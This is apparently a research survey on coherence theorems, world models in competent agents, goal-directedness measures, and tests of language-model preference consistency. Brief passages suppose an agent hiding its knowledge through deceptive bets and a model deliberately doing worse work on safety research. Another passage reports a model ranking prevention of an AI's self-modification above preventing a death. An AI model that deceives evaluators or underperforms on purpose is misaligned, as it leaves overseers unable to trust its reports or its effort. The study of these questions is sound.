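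The agent also needs memory to win these bets. Suppose it hears three growls from the left and then one from the right. The probability that the next growl will come from the left is then 83%. If it has heard only two growls, both from the right, that probability is 17%. An agent that remembers only the latest growl can't distinguish these histories, so it must bet the same way after both. If the two histories are equally common, it will win half of these bets, when it could have won 83%. Nayebi derives a minimum loss for any agent whose memory merges histories that call for confident opposite bets.

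Earlier work had shown that belief states are sufficient for acting optimally, and Nayebi shows that something like them is also necessary, though a simple counter, like the one that can play the tiger game, is enough.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that must act in several worlds without being told which one they are in. Suppose the engineer no longer tells the passenger when her two buttons have been swapped. In Berkeley, the left button keeps her there under one wiring and sends her away under the other. If she does nearly as well as possible under both, her memory must differ between the two wirings by the time the choice matters. For example, she might remember what happened when she last pressed left.

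Her memory has to distinguish the wirings, but it doesn't have to include the odds of reaching Berkeley. Yamin and colleagues recover transition probabilities by adding goals that test one-step predictions and assuming that the agent's memory is good enough to estimate each action's value for those goals. This assumption already contains much of the conclusion, since the values are themselves predictions about the next state.

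Testing an agent's predictions often means putting it in the same situation repeatedly. In the taxi world the passenger can return to San Francisco, but in the tiger game she can't make the same growls recur. Goyal and Yadav therefore assume that the world can start afresh, so that the same history has a chance to recur. This can take a very long time, because there are about a million possible sequences of 20 growls. They show that a history leading to nearly the same belief is enough, which adds only a small error and reduces the number of samples exponentially. For 20 growls about one tiger, the belief depends only on how many more growls came from one side than the other, and this difference has only 21 possible values.

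### Three bits from one reward

The agents so far have had to accept many goals. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) studies an agent with only one goal, to maximise a reward that varies with the state. The agent sees the whole state, has no memory, never randomises and is exactly optimal. An observer knows the reward but at first considers every set of transition probabilities equally likely. If there are *n* states and *m* actions, learning which policy is optimal gives the observer exactly *n* log₂ *m* bits of information about the world.

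In a world with three cities and two actions, there are eight policies, and learning which one is optimal gives 3 × log₂ 2 = 3 bits of information about the world. Swapping the effects of the two actions in one city turns any world where a given policy is optimal into one where another policy is optimal. Each policy is therefore optimal in one-eighth of the possible worlds, apart from ties, which have zero probability. Learning the optimal policy rules out the other seven-eighths, whichever non-constant reward the agent maximises. The result holds for discounted rewards, long-run averages and, with minor conditions, totals over a fixed period.

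Three bits is the most that three choices between two actions can convey, but it is a tiny part of a complete description. Specifying the transition probabilities in such a world takes 12 independent numbers, each with infinitely many possible values.

The information also depends on knowing that the policy is optimal. Suppose a passenger always chooses the first action on the menu without reading the rest. This policy is optimal in one-eighth of the possible worlds. An observer who learns that the passenger is in one of those worlds gains three bits, although the passenger knows nothing about the taxis. The *n* log₂ *m* result therefore measures what an observer can infer, and is weak evidence of a model inside the agent. Luck is a much less plausible explanation when an agent succeeds at many goals.

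### Competence without goals of its own

| Result | Goals | What the agent sees | Resets | What its policy or memory must contain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richens and colleagues | Many, about states and actions | Everything | None, since it can return to any state | Transition probabilities |
| Cifuentes | Many, about true states | Possibly nothing | None, since random movement eventually returns to every state | Transition probabilities |
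| Nayebi, partially observed case | Bets on future observations | Part of the world | None for the memory result | Distinctions between histories that call for opposite bets |
| Goyal and Yadav | A rich range | Part of the world | Needed to recreate histories | A model that predicts observations |
| Yamin and colleagues | Many, in several worlds | The state, but not which world it is in | A hidden world for each episode | Distinctions between worlds that need different actions |
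| Harwood and colleagues | One reward on states | Everything | None | *n* log₂ *m* bits about the world |

These theorems avoid the vacuity that Shah identified, because we choose the goal that the agent is tested on. His twitching robot maximises a utility function that rewards twitching, but it will do badly if we ask it to go to Berkeley, however we describe its values. Richens and colleagues also argue that assuming competence is easier to defend than assuming that agents have world models, because we can measure competence.

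Knowing an agent's goal also limits the beliefs we can attribute to it, whereas if we can choose both the goal and the beliefs, almost any behaviour fits some combination. Classical representation theorems, such as the statistician Leonard Savage's, derive both a utility function and a set of beliefs from an agent's preferences. Richens and colleagues point out that these beliefs need not reflect anything the agent has learned about the world. Their own theorem recovers the real probabilities because it assumes that the agent succeeds in the real environment. If we assume instead that the agent does well according to its own model, the same method recovers that model, even if it is false.

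The method works only if the agent is trying to win. A passenger who wants to hide what she knows could bet as though the chance of reaching Berkeley were 30%. Her bets would be consistent, so we would notice the deception only if we counted how often she won or measured the odds ourselves.

We can't infer from any of this what an agent will want when nobody gives it a goal. A satellite navigation system contains a map and can find a route to any address, but it doesn't prefer one address to another. Richens and colleagues likewise assume an agent that receives its goal as an input. A passenger with a stable goal of her own, who went to Berkeley whatever we asked, would fail their test of competence. She could pass only if she also pursued our goals, perhaps because she expected this to get her to Berkeley later. Harwood and colleagues give their agent a single fixed reward, but they assume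 this reward rather than deriving it from the agent's success.

An accurate model would make a system better at pursuing lasting goals if it had them, and therefore potentially more dangerous. But a system with an accurate model can still keep returning to the same states. For example, a competent taxi will drive in a loop if its users keep asking for Berkeley, then San Jose, then San Francisco.

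## Policies trained in small environments and coherence by degree

A yes-or-no test of coherence tends to give extreme results. In a world with ten states, the end-state theorem excludes either almost no policies or almost all of them, depending on the tie rule. If rewards may depend on actions, every deterministic policy passes. Real agents also make mistakes, so few would pass a strict test. Several researchers have therefore tried to measure how coherent, or how goal-directed, a policy is. Their measures can separate some purposeful policies from random ones in very small worlds. But the scores depend on what we let the agent value, and an attempt to score trained agents in a larger world mostly failed.

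### Drawing rewards before policies

Ngo had suggested in 2019 that we ask how goal-directed an agent is. Five years later he mentored and co-wrote a study that turned the question into a number. Xu, Ngo and Soto (2024), in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments*, compare two ways of picking a policy at random. We can draw an action for each state, which makes every policy equally likely. Or we can draw a random reward for each transition, meaning each move from one state to another, and then pick a policy that is optimal for those rewards. The coherence of a policy π is the ratio

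C(π) = P(π | we draw rewards first) / P(π | we draw policies directly)

A score above 1 means that π is optimal for a larger share of rewards than the average policy.

The taxi world is small enough to calculate this exactly. First suppose we draw a reward between −1 and 1 for each city instead of each transition, with a discount factor of 0.9. The passenger then always stays in the best city, and always rides if the best city is one ride away. In the third city, she stays only if its reward is almost as high as the best city's, which happens in 5% of draws.

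| Policy | Number of policies | Chance of each if we draw rewards first | Chance of each if we draw policies directly | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in one city, ride from the other two | 3 | 31.7% | 12.5% | 2.5 |
| Stay in two cities, ride from the third | 3 | 1.7% | 12.5% | 0.13 |
| Always ride | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |
| Never ride | 1 | 0 | 12.5% | 0 |

All six policies in the first two rows passed the yes-or-no test, but the score shows that three of them make sense only for someone who finds two cities almost equally good.

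But Xu, Ngo and Soto drew random rewards for transitions. If every stay and every ride has its own reward, endless circling is the best policy about 17% of the time, and its score rises from 0 to 1.3. So the ratio makes coherence a matter of degree, but we still have to decide what the agent may value.

Xu, Ngo and Soto also tried to favour simple goals. A reward that applies to only a few transitions takes less time to describe, so they used sparseness as a proxy for simplicity. They drew a random number of transitions, gave them random rewards and left the rest at zero. Circling can still score well under sparse rewards, however. Suppose we pick one of the six transitions in the taxi world at random and give it a positive reward. Half the time it is a ride, and circling forever is then optimal because the passenger collects the reward once per lap. Circling now scores 4, the highest of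 all eight policies.

### Estimating the ratio with a classifier

With ten states and four actions there are about a million policies, which makes it hard to count how often each one is optimal, so Xu, Ngo and Soto use an indirect method. They imagine flipping a coin to decide which way to draw a policy, and train a classifier to predict the result of the flip from the policy. If the classifier gives a probability *p* that rewards were drawn first, Bayes's rule implies that the score is *p*/(1 − *p*). In the taxi world, a perfect classifier would give a probability of 72% for a passenger who stays in only one city, and 0.72/0.28 is about 2.5, as in the table.

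The experiment used 10,000 random deterministic worlds, each with ten states, four actions and a discount factor of 0.9. Every state had an action that kept the agent where it was. The policies were optimal for sparse rewards in half the worlds and random in the other half. The classifiers had no access to the rewards. The most informative feature was how often the policy stayed put, followed by the number of states directly reachable from those it visited, and then how long it took to start repeating itself. Combining features improved accuracy by only one to four percentage points, and a small neural network did no better than logistic regression, a much simpler statistical method.

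Optimal policies stayed put less often than random ones and passed through states with more exits. Xu, Ngo and Soto connect this to earlier work by the AI researcher Alex Turner, who argued that optimal policies tend to keep their options open and that this resembles seeking power. The first result may have a simpler explanation. If one action in four does nothing, a random policy gets stuck in 2.5 of the ten states on average, while an optimal policy stops only where stopping brings more reward. Xu, Ngo and Soto also caution that moving towards high rewards in a fixed world may differ from changing the world in a high-impact way, which matters more for AI risk.

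The method worked less well in worlds with less structure. When each action could lead to any state with random probabilities, 10,000 random rewards produced almost as many different optimal policies, and no policy came up more than three times. This makes sense, because if all actions lead to similar prospects, the immediate reward decides the choice and every policy is about equally likely to be optimal. But the count is only weak evidence that policies are equally likely. In a world with a million policies, we would expect much the same result even if a fifth of them were five times as likely as the average to be optimal and the rest were never optimal.

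A comment under the post proposes a measure that needs no classifier. It applies to a part of the world where the agent earns nothing until it leaves. We check whether the agent always takes the shortest path to the exit it uses. For each pair of exits, we check whether there is a fixed number of extra steps the agent will take to reach the better one. Finally, we check whether these comparisons give a ranking of all the exits. An agent would lose points for each contradiction instead of failing outright. The measure is close to a graded version of the end-state theorem, and it requires knowing which parts of the world have no rewards.

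### Taxi drivers trained by reinforcement learning

In the follow-up, *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) apply the same ratio, which they call goal-directedness, to policies that learn from experience. They used Taxi, a standard test problem with 500 states and six actions, in which a program drives around a small grid to pick up a passenger and drop her off. They trained 50 policies on sparse rewards, where only 1% of states had a reward noticeably different from zero, and 50 on dense rewards, where every state had a random reward. They used Q-learning, which keeps a table of how good each action seems in each state and corrects it after every step.

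Classifiers learned to tell the two groups apart with low error, and others learned to tell trained policies from random ones. The harder question was whether they had learned to recognise goal-directedness. Xu and Rivera tried them on policies made in other ways:

- Policies trained on the game's own reward, which is mainly a single large payment for a delivery, looked to the classifiers like policies trained on dense rewards.
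- Policies improved by tree search, which simulates many possible continuations before each move, got about the same rating as the policies they started from. Xu and Rivera had expected a higher one.
- When they changed about half of the actions that kept the taxi in place, the classifiers grouped the policies even more firmly with those trained on dense rewards.
- When they scrambled 70 to 80 actions so that the taxi got stuck in loops and its policy fitted no end-state values, the rating hardly changed.

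The most revealing test swapped the actions in pairs, so that the taxi drove north instead of south and east instead of west. The swap should wreck a policy's ability to reach anything, though it doesn't affect a taxi that is standing still. The policy's rating stayed the same. Xu and Rivera took this as strong evidence that the classifiers were measuring something like how often the taxi stays put. They call these experiments inconclusive, but that seems too favorable to the classifiers.

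They also checked whether a table of values comes closer to satisfying Wentworth's consistency condition during training. The mismatch grew instead, but this doesn't show that training made the agent less coherent. Taxi deducts one point for almost every step, so a correct table should violate a condition that assumes no reward, while a table of zeros satisfies it.

Xu and Rivera tried a similar classifier on the language model LLaMA-2, which they had trained on mathematics problems with feedback on either every word fragment or only a few. The classifier distinguished the versions on a second set of problems. This shows that sparse feedback leaves a detectable trace in a model, but is far from showing that the model pursues sparse goals.

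### How well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it. Their measure is called maximum-entropy goal-directedness. For a given utility function, they consider agents at every level of competence, from hopeless to perfect, and assume that each behaves as randomly as it can at that level. The score is how much better the best of these models predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess does:

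score = max over models m of E[ Σ ( log m(action | situation) − log(1 / number of actions) ) ]

In their example, a mouse can go left or right, with cheese on one side. A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2, which is the maximum for a single choice between two actions. A mouse that always goes away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as unlikely to be an accident.

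When we don't know the utility function, we can pick some variables that the agent might care about and take the highest score for any utility function on them. On the ring of three positions, suppose that the agent makes one decision, is equally likely to start anywhere, and may care about its final position. We can then compare this measure with the reward-sampling ratio:

| Final positions the policy uses | Number of policies | Reward-sampling ratio | Maximum-entropy score |
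|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly two | 18 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Only one | 3 | 9 | 1.10 |

The two measures agree on the six policies that the end-state theorem excludes but differ on the eighteen in the middle row. This is because the ratio counts only exactly optimal policies, and these eighteen are optimal only when two positions tie for best. The maximum-entropy measure counts them as partial evidence of a goal. Xu, Ngo and Soto suggest also drawing nearly optimal policies, which would narrow the gap.

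The choice of variables matters as much as before. If the utility function can depend on the agent's starting position and its action, all 27 policies score 1.10. MacDermott and colleagues point out that every deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions if we allow enough utility functions, so scoring a language model on the text it writes would be uninformative. An agent can also score low because the chosen variables leave out what it cares about.

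The measure was tested in a small grid world with a cliff, where wind sometimes pushes the agent towards the edge. The agent's score fell towards zero as its actions were made more random. Enlarging the goal area from one square to four made the task easier and lowered the optimal policy's score for the true reward, because more policies did well and success was weaker evidence that the agent was pursuing that reward. But the policy's score for the best-fitting utility function stayed high. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of just those squares explained its behaviour better than the true reward did.

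MacDermott and colleagues also prove that if an agent can affect next week only through the state of the world tomorrow, its score for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its score for next week's. We can therefore find evidence of a long-term goal without waiting for the distant outcome. However, a high score for tomorrow's state doesn't show that the agent cares about next week.

### Simple goals and complicated behaviour

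The AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, takes a different approach, based on description length. As Xu and Rivera restate her definition, it looks for a goal that is much simpler than any policy that does as well at it:

g(π) = max over goals U of [ length of the shortest policy that does at least as well as π on U − length of U ]

This deals with Shah's construction. A utility function that rewards a robot for its exact sequence of twitches is about as long as the description of the twitches, so the difference is close to zero. Winning at chess is simple to describe, and we might expect a policy that wins to be much longer than that description.

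A very good policy can also have a short description. A program that plays perfect chess by examining every possible continuation fits on a few pages, though it would never finish in practice. A reader raised this kind of problem in a comment on Kosoy's article, arguing that some very agentic programs would get low scores because explicit search is simple to write down. Kosoy replied that she was well aware of this and that the definition is only a toy model. A realistic version would also count computing time, so a short program with an impractically long running time would no longer count as simple.

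Each measure requires different information. The reward-sampling ratio requires a complete map of the world and a decision about which rewards are likely. The maximum-entropy score requires running other policies in the same environment and measuring the chosen variables, so a record of past behaviour isn't enough. Kosoy's definition requires no particular map, since it averages over all computable worlds, but no algorithm can calculate it exactly.

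### Policies that ignore their own future choices

Karwowski and Douglas (2026), in *Incoherence in Goal-Conditioned Autoregressive Models*, assume that we know the goal and ask whether an agent's present choices fit its later ones. They study models that learn from records of behaviour to predict actions one at a time. To get such a model to pursue a goal, we ask it at each step which action someone who is going to succeed would take. But the model estimates the chance of success as if the people in the records were going to make the later choices, although it will make them itself.

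In their example, a runner can take a ridge or a forest path. The ridge path forks, with one branch leading to certain success and the other into a chasm. The forest path succeeds three times in four whatever the runner does. If the people in the records chose a branch at random, the ridge worked for them half the time. A model that predicts a successful runner's actions therefore weighs the paths 1/2 to 3/4 and takes the ridge only 40% of the time. But this model never takes the branch into the chasm, so the ridge would work for it every time. The weights should have been 1 to 3/4, which gives the ridge 57%.

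Karwowski and Douglas define incoherence as the gap between these two sets of probabilities. Let π_Q be the policy that gives each action a probability in proportion to its chance of success if the agent follows π afterwards. The incoherence of π is then

κ(π) = Σ over steps t of E[ KL( π(· | s_t) ‖ π_Q(· | s_t) ) ]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only if they are the same. For the runner, it is about 0.06.

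The remedy is to let the model act, add its own behaviour to the records and train it again. After each round its estimates reflect what it will do, and its chance of success never falls. The runner's odds of taking the ridge rise by a third each round, which raises the probability from 40% to 47%, then 54%, and 95% after ten more rounds. Karwowski and Douglas prove that if the original behaviour gives every action some probability, the process ends with an optimal policy. In a deterministic environment, *n* rounds have the same effect as one round with every probability of success raised to the power *n*.

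The runner's incoherence, measured against a fixed standard, falls to about 0.002 by the third round and then rises, because the runner becomes more decisive than the standard, which gives the ridge 57%. The incoherence vanishes in the limit only if the standard puts more and more weight on the better action as training goes on.

A policy can be coherent in this sense and still perform badly. Suppose a runner would always take the wrong branch at the fork on the ridge, and so always chooses the forest. That choice is sensible given the mistake the runner would make, and the measure doesn't count the mistake because the runner never reaches the fork. The policy has zero incoherence but succeeds only 75% of the time. Retraining can't help, because the records contain no example of the correct branch.

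Karwowski and Douglas found that in 140 small random worlds, incoherence fell almost exactly as success rose over four rounds of retraining, with an average correlation of 0.98. Any two quantities that move steadily over so few rounds will be strongly correlated, so this figure is less impressive than it sounds. The proof still gives some support to the idea that training on results makes an agent's choices at different times consistent with one another. But that consistency is relative to a reward the trainers chose, so we can't infer from it whether the agent will have goals of its own.

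### Agents that construct their own states

All these measures start from a list of states. An MDP also has the *Markov property*, meaning that the present state and action contain everything relevant to what happens next. Harutyunyan and colleagues object that deep reinforcement-learning agents, which use large neural networks, construct their states from what they observe, and these states may never have the Markov property. Treating the world as a POMDP, the usual response, still assumes a perfect set of states outside the agent. They argue for studying how an agent and its surroundings shape each other instead. Expert Tetris players, for example, rotate pieces on the screen rather than in their heads, which makes the situation easier to read even though it uses extra moves.

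Harutyunyan and colleagues use "coherence" to mean a good fit between agent and environment, which has little to do with maximising a utility function. They suggest representing it with complex numbers but offer no experiments. Their claim that reward alone can't explain such behaviour is philosophical, and an agent that rotates a Tetris piece to see it better may simply be earning more points. Their observation about states is still a problem for the measures above.

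Suppose a passenger can't tell the three cities apart. She has only two deterministic policies, always riding and never riding, and these are the two that scored zero when we drew rewards for cities. An observer who uses the cities as states would conclude that she has no goal, even though she may badly want to be in Berkeley. The comparison with randomly drawn policies is also wrong for her, since she could never have followed the other six policies.

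If we instead use the agent's internal states, or the complete history of its observations, which Harutyunyan and colleagues accept is always Markov, the test may rule out nothing. The same is true when we interpret a machine as solving a POMDP of our choice, or when paths in a world never merge.

*Goals and the Structure of Experience* (2025) proposes that an agent's description of the world and its sense of what is desirable may both develop from its goal, each depending on the other. That may be why it's hard to choose the states first and look for goals afterwards. For example, someone who collects taxi receipts has to distinguish being in Berkeley with a receipt from being there without one, while someone who just wants to be in Berkeley doesn't. An observer who decides whether to include receipts in the model has therefore already guessed something about what the passenger wants.

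## Language-model agents and whether training makes them coherent

We can write down every state and check every policy for a taxi passenger with three cities, but not for a language model that writes code or shops online. Researchers have therefore asked such models thousands of questions, given them the same task many times and followed them through tasks with many steps. The results bear on the argument that if training and competition push AI systems towards coherence, it may help us predict what they do, even though no theorem forces it on them. This argument doesn't require coherence to rule out any behaviour. So far, larger models have given more consistent answers to questions about simple choices, but the answers change with the setting and often fail to predict what a model does.

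### Coherence as a pressure

In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Katja Grace (2021) accepted Shah's point that any behaviour fits some utility function, but argued that coherence can make a twitching robot very unlikely without making it impossible. She described three ways this could happen. An agent may notice that its preferences conflict and revise them, its designers or a training process that rewards success may remove the conflict, or coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones.

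Grace's main point is that coherence depends on what an agent wants as well as on what it does. In her example, an assistant buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user ends up paying $6 and can't go to the morning classes. If the assistant wants the user to have money and a good membership, but weighs the two differently each time, it is wasting a dollar a week by its own standards and has a reason to change. An observer could instead say that the assistant likes this exact sequence of purchases.

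She expects such changes to make agents more goal-directed. Suppose a creature has no settled view on whether a red ball is worth ten blue balls or fifteen. If it becomes coherent, it will probably settle on about twelve. It is much less likely to start wanting one particular sequence of red and blue balls, or something unrelated to balls. After settling, it will pursue roughly what it pursued before, with less waste.

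Grace also describes a creature that values a red ball at fifteen blue balls on Tuesdays and ten on other days. These preferences are coherent, so the creature has no reason of its own to change them. But an owner who wouldn't pay $13 for a red ball will be annoyed if the creature buys one for $15 because it is Tuesday. The pressure to change comes from the owner's view that a ball is the same on any day. Similarly, training on results tends to remove the inconsistencies that trainers notice and care about, which may not be all of them.

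Yudkowsky's expectation that a powerful AI will show no incoherence that humans could spot also depends on the AI having gone through strong and general optimisation, a condition stated in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. A system might become powerful without such optimisation, for instance by running a fixed set of algorithms on far more hardware. Yudkowsky gave a 75% probability that an AI powerful enough to threaten human survival will have been optimised in this way.

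### Replies from Ngo and Shah

Ngo replied to Grace that the missing step is explaining what it means for a real agent to be a coherent utility maximiser. If we define its utility function by its behaviour, Shah's objection applies. Grace appeals to internal preferences instead, but she identifies these by a tendency to favour certain outcomes, which is again behaviour.

Ngo compared utility to health points in a computer game. A character dies when its health points reach zero, and we could prove theorems about these points. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but a surgeon who tried to design an artificial liver with as many health points as possible would make little progress. Another participant replied that a theorem showing doctors how to ration care using health points would still be very valuable. Ngo agreed that it might help with rationing, but he worried about people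 using utility functions to work out how an AI system is built.

Shah replied that he had been arguing against a different claim, that intelligence alone implies caring about something. He thought Grace's argument made sense for an agent that already cares about fairly simple things, though he didn't know how strong the effect was. He thought it at best questionable whether GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cared about things. Grace largely agreed, and suggested that coherence might turn weak goals into strong ones but have no effect on a system without goals.

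We don't know how strong the pressure toward coherence is, even where it exists. Grace notes that people still make inconsistent choices between Allais's gambles after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. An agent can also fix one costly mistake without becoming coherent in general. The gym assistant could learn to refuse discounts, just as an agent with incomplete preferences can avoid a money pump by remembering what it has turned down.

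### Choosing between two outcomes

The best-known evidence that language models become more coherent comes from *Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025). They wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and allowed them to answer only "A" or "B". They used the answers to estimate each outcome's average utility and how much it varied.

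If a model answered at random, a quarter of all triples would form a cycle, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are circular. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of triples did. The estimated utilities also predicted the other answers of larger models better than those of smaller ones.

This test treats two questions as the same if they offer the same pair of outcomes. Mazeika and colleagues asked each question in both orders and averaged the answers. Shah's example of an agent that always takes the option labelled "A" would therefore count as indifferent between all 500 outcomes, although its behaviour is perfectly regular. Averaging is sensible if we want to measure preferences over outcomes, but it assumes that labels have no value to the model.

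Another test by Mazeika and colleagues resembles the condition on end-state values. They wrote 20 small stories, each with two starting situations and two possible endings. If one start leads to the good ending 70% of the time and the other only 20%, a model that cares about endings should prefer the first. In larger models, the utilities of all four situations came closer to what some set of values on the endings would imply. The fit was poor when they replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

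Mazeika and colleagues' results on delayed rewards point the other way. They offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum after one to sixty months. GPT-4o's answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which falls steeply at first and then flattens, and hyperbolic curves fitted the answers of larger models better. They take this to mean that the models give considerable weight to the distant future. But hyperbolic discounting can make an agent change its mind as time passes.

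Suppose an agent values a payment due in *n* months at 1/(1 + 0.1*n*) of its amount. It prefers $1,000 today to $1,080 next month, which is worth $982 to it. But it prefers $1,080 in 13 months, worth $470, to $1,000 in 12 months, worth $455. If it still discounts the same way a year later, it will switch to the $1,000. Every choice in the experiment was between money now and money later, so we can't tell whether the models would switch like this.

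### Rankings that change with the setting

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked whether a single ranking plus random noise can explain models' inconsistent answers. They had seven models compare every pair within each of four sets of 50 items. The models chose which of two jokes was funnier, which person a runaway car should hit, which city had more people and which isotope had the longer half-life. GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but the old woman rather than the athlete.

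Mixing different wordings or orders of the options could produce such a cycle, so Chawla and colleagues also analysed each wording and order separately. They still found significant inconsistency for every model and set of items. Here the same situation means the same pair in the same words and order, which is about the narrowest definition a test of repeated questions can use.

Their statistical test is stricter than a search for cycles. If a model picks A over B and B over C at least half the time, it must pick A over C at least as often as it makes either of the other choices. A model can fail this test and still fit the kind of utility function Mazeika and colleagues used, because that kind lets some utilities vary more than others. Suppose a model is sure that B is better than C but has no settled view of A. It might pick B over C nearly always, A over B 63% of the time, and A over C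 only 75% of the time. Cycles like the one with the athlete are stronger evidence, because no choice of averages and variances for the utilities can produce them.

Chawla and colleagues suggest that a model draws on several rankings, each of them consistent. Suppose it uses the ranking A, B, C a third of the time, B, C, A another third, and C, A, B the rest. It then picks A over B two-thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and C over A, so its overall preferences form a cycle. A mixture of rankings often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. For the runaway car, the effective number of rankings ranged from one for Gemma 4 31B to almost five for DeepSeek-R1 14B.

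They interpret this as a sign that models hold plural values, which may come from the millions of authors they learned from. Plural values can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen 2.5 14B needed about four and a half rankings for half-lives, which have only one right order. If we count the ranking in use as part of the situation, each answer becomes coherent again, much as the taxi receipt made circling coherent.

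In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) asked five models to choose between outcomes while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no task at all. They used 50 of the kinds of outcome that Mazeika and colleagues had studied, and asked about every pair 20 times in each setting.

The overall ranking of outcomes hardly changed between settings, with an average correlation of 0.96 between the rankings in two settings, where 1 means an identical order. But on average, 61% of a model's outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI's self-modification above preventing a death for six of seven world regions. With no task, or when writing a news article or Reddit post, it did so for none of the regions.

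The rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed more. For the median pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Some of the much larger changes may be artefacts, since each rate is a ratio of two utilities and can become very large when the denominator is close to zero. The rate between money and human life, which is easier to interpret, varied by a factor of about 1.9.

An agent with a single budget for all its tasks could lose from this, as Alice did when she traded fruit at inconsistent rates. It might buy something at a high price in one setting and sell it at a low price in another. A model that answers each question separately has no budget to lose. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a model's preferences change or only its guess about what the user expects. For example, a model asked to write a Reddit post may just be choosing what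 such a post would say.

Models' judgements of other people's preferences are also inconsistent. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether six models' numerical judgements of what a user wants could all come from one stable utility function measured in dollars, and found that they could not. This matters because some automated systems base decisions on such judgements.

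### Whether stated preferences guide behaviour

Consistent answers would tell us more about an AI system's future actions if the system also acted on them. Mazeika and colleagues asked models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. But the models were still answering questions about their preferences, not acting on them.

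Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked at the quality of models' work instead. They first estimated seven models' preferences over religions, animal species, countries and policies. A single utility ranking for each model and subject predicted 94% of the remaining choices on average. They then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. If a model's work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome near either the top or the bottom of that model's ranking.

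Other language models judged the work without knowing which outcome was at stake. They preferred the work done for the better outcome 51.2% of the time, which is consistent with chance. When Zhou and Ackerman urged the models doing the work to try hard, the judges preferred the result 77% of the time, so those models could have done better. But when the sponsor offered to fund a harmful cause if the work won, the judges preferred that work to work done with no cause attached only 40% of the time.

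The experiment keeps the task the same and changes the stakes, so a model that acted on its stated preferences would work differently as the stakes changed. The result is good evidence against a strong link between stated preferences and effort. A weak link is still possible, because many outcomes at both ends of the rankings involved saving lives, and the difference between two good causes may be too small to affect the work. Harmful causes did have an effect, which training against harmful requests could explain.

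Suppose a model does worse work on a coding task when the user says it is for safety research than when the user says it is for making AI more capable. This behavior is inconsistent unless we allow the model's values to depend on what the work is for.

*Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) points out that a utility function can summarise a pattern of choices without identifying what inside the model produces them. A more useful test is whether a function estimated in one environment predicts choices in another. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, ran this test with three multi-round games in which what is best for a player can conflict with what is best for the group or the environment.

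Preferences estimated from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks did not consistently predict how the language models played. But a utility function estimated from one game, together with a model of the player's mistakes, helped predict play in the other games. This suggests that the language models acted somewhat consistently across games.

Abels and colleagues' method treats two moments as the same if the number of remaining rounds and the relevant history agree. It allows for players who look only one step ahead, repeat their last move or choose at random, and it estimates how much players discount the future. If a player doesn't discount, the gains from each round add up to the final utility minus the present one, so the player ranks its moves by the final outcome alone. The end-state theorem assumes that players rank moves this way, while this method lets researchers estimate how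 nearly they do. Allowing for so many kinds of mistake makes almost any play easier to explain, so the method's predictions for other games matter more than its fit within one game.

### Random failures and consistent ones

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether AI systems fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing something different each time. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts. *Bias* is the error of its average answer, and *variance* measures how much individual answers differ from that average. Their measure of incoherence is

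variance / (bias² + variance)

For example, suppose there are two possible answers and a model picks the wrong one a fraction *q* of the time. With squared error, one of the versions Hägele and colleagues tried, bias² is 2*q*² and variance is 2*q*(1 − *q*), so the measure is 1 − *q*. A model that is wrong 1% of the time scores 99%, while one wrong 90% of the time scores 10%.

This is a very different property from the coherence of the theorems, as some agents from earlier examples show:

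| Agent | How often it fails | Incoherence by this measure | Coherent in the theorems' sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent that opens a door once it has heard two more growls from the tiger's side than from the other | 3% | 97% | Yes |
| A model that tosses a coin between two answers | 50% | 50% | Only if both answers are equally good to it |
| A passenger who should stay in Berkeley but always circles | 100% | 0% | Not if only the cities have value |

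The tiger agent scores badly because the measure treats all games with the tiger on the left as the same situation, although the agent hears different growls in each. For the language models, the same situation means the same question or programming task. Hägele and colleagues also varied the worked examples that preceded the multiple-choice questions.

Their measure compares the two kinds of error, which is reasonable because they want to know what failures will look like, not how common they will be. In their tests on science questions, programming and safety questions, the measure rose with the length of a model's reasoning or the number of actions it took. It was also higher for long attempts than for short attempts at the same question, although both were about equally accurate, so the rise is not just a result of harder questions usually needing longer reasoning.

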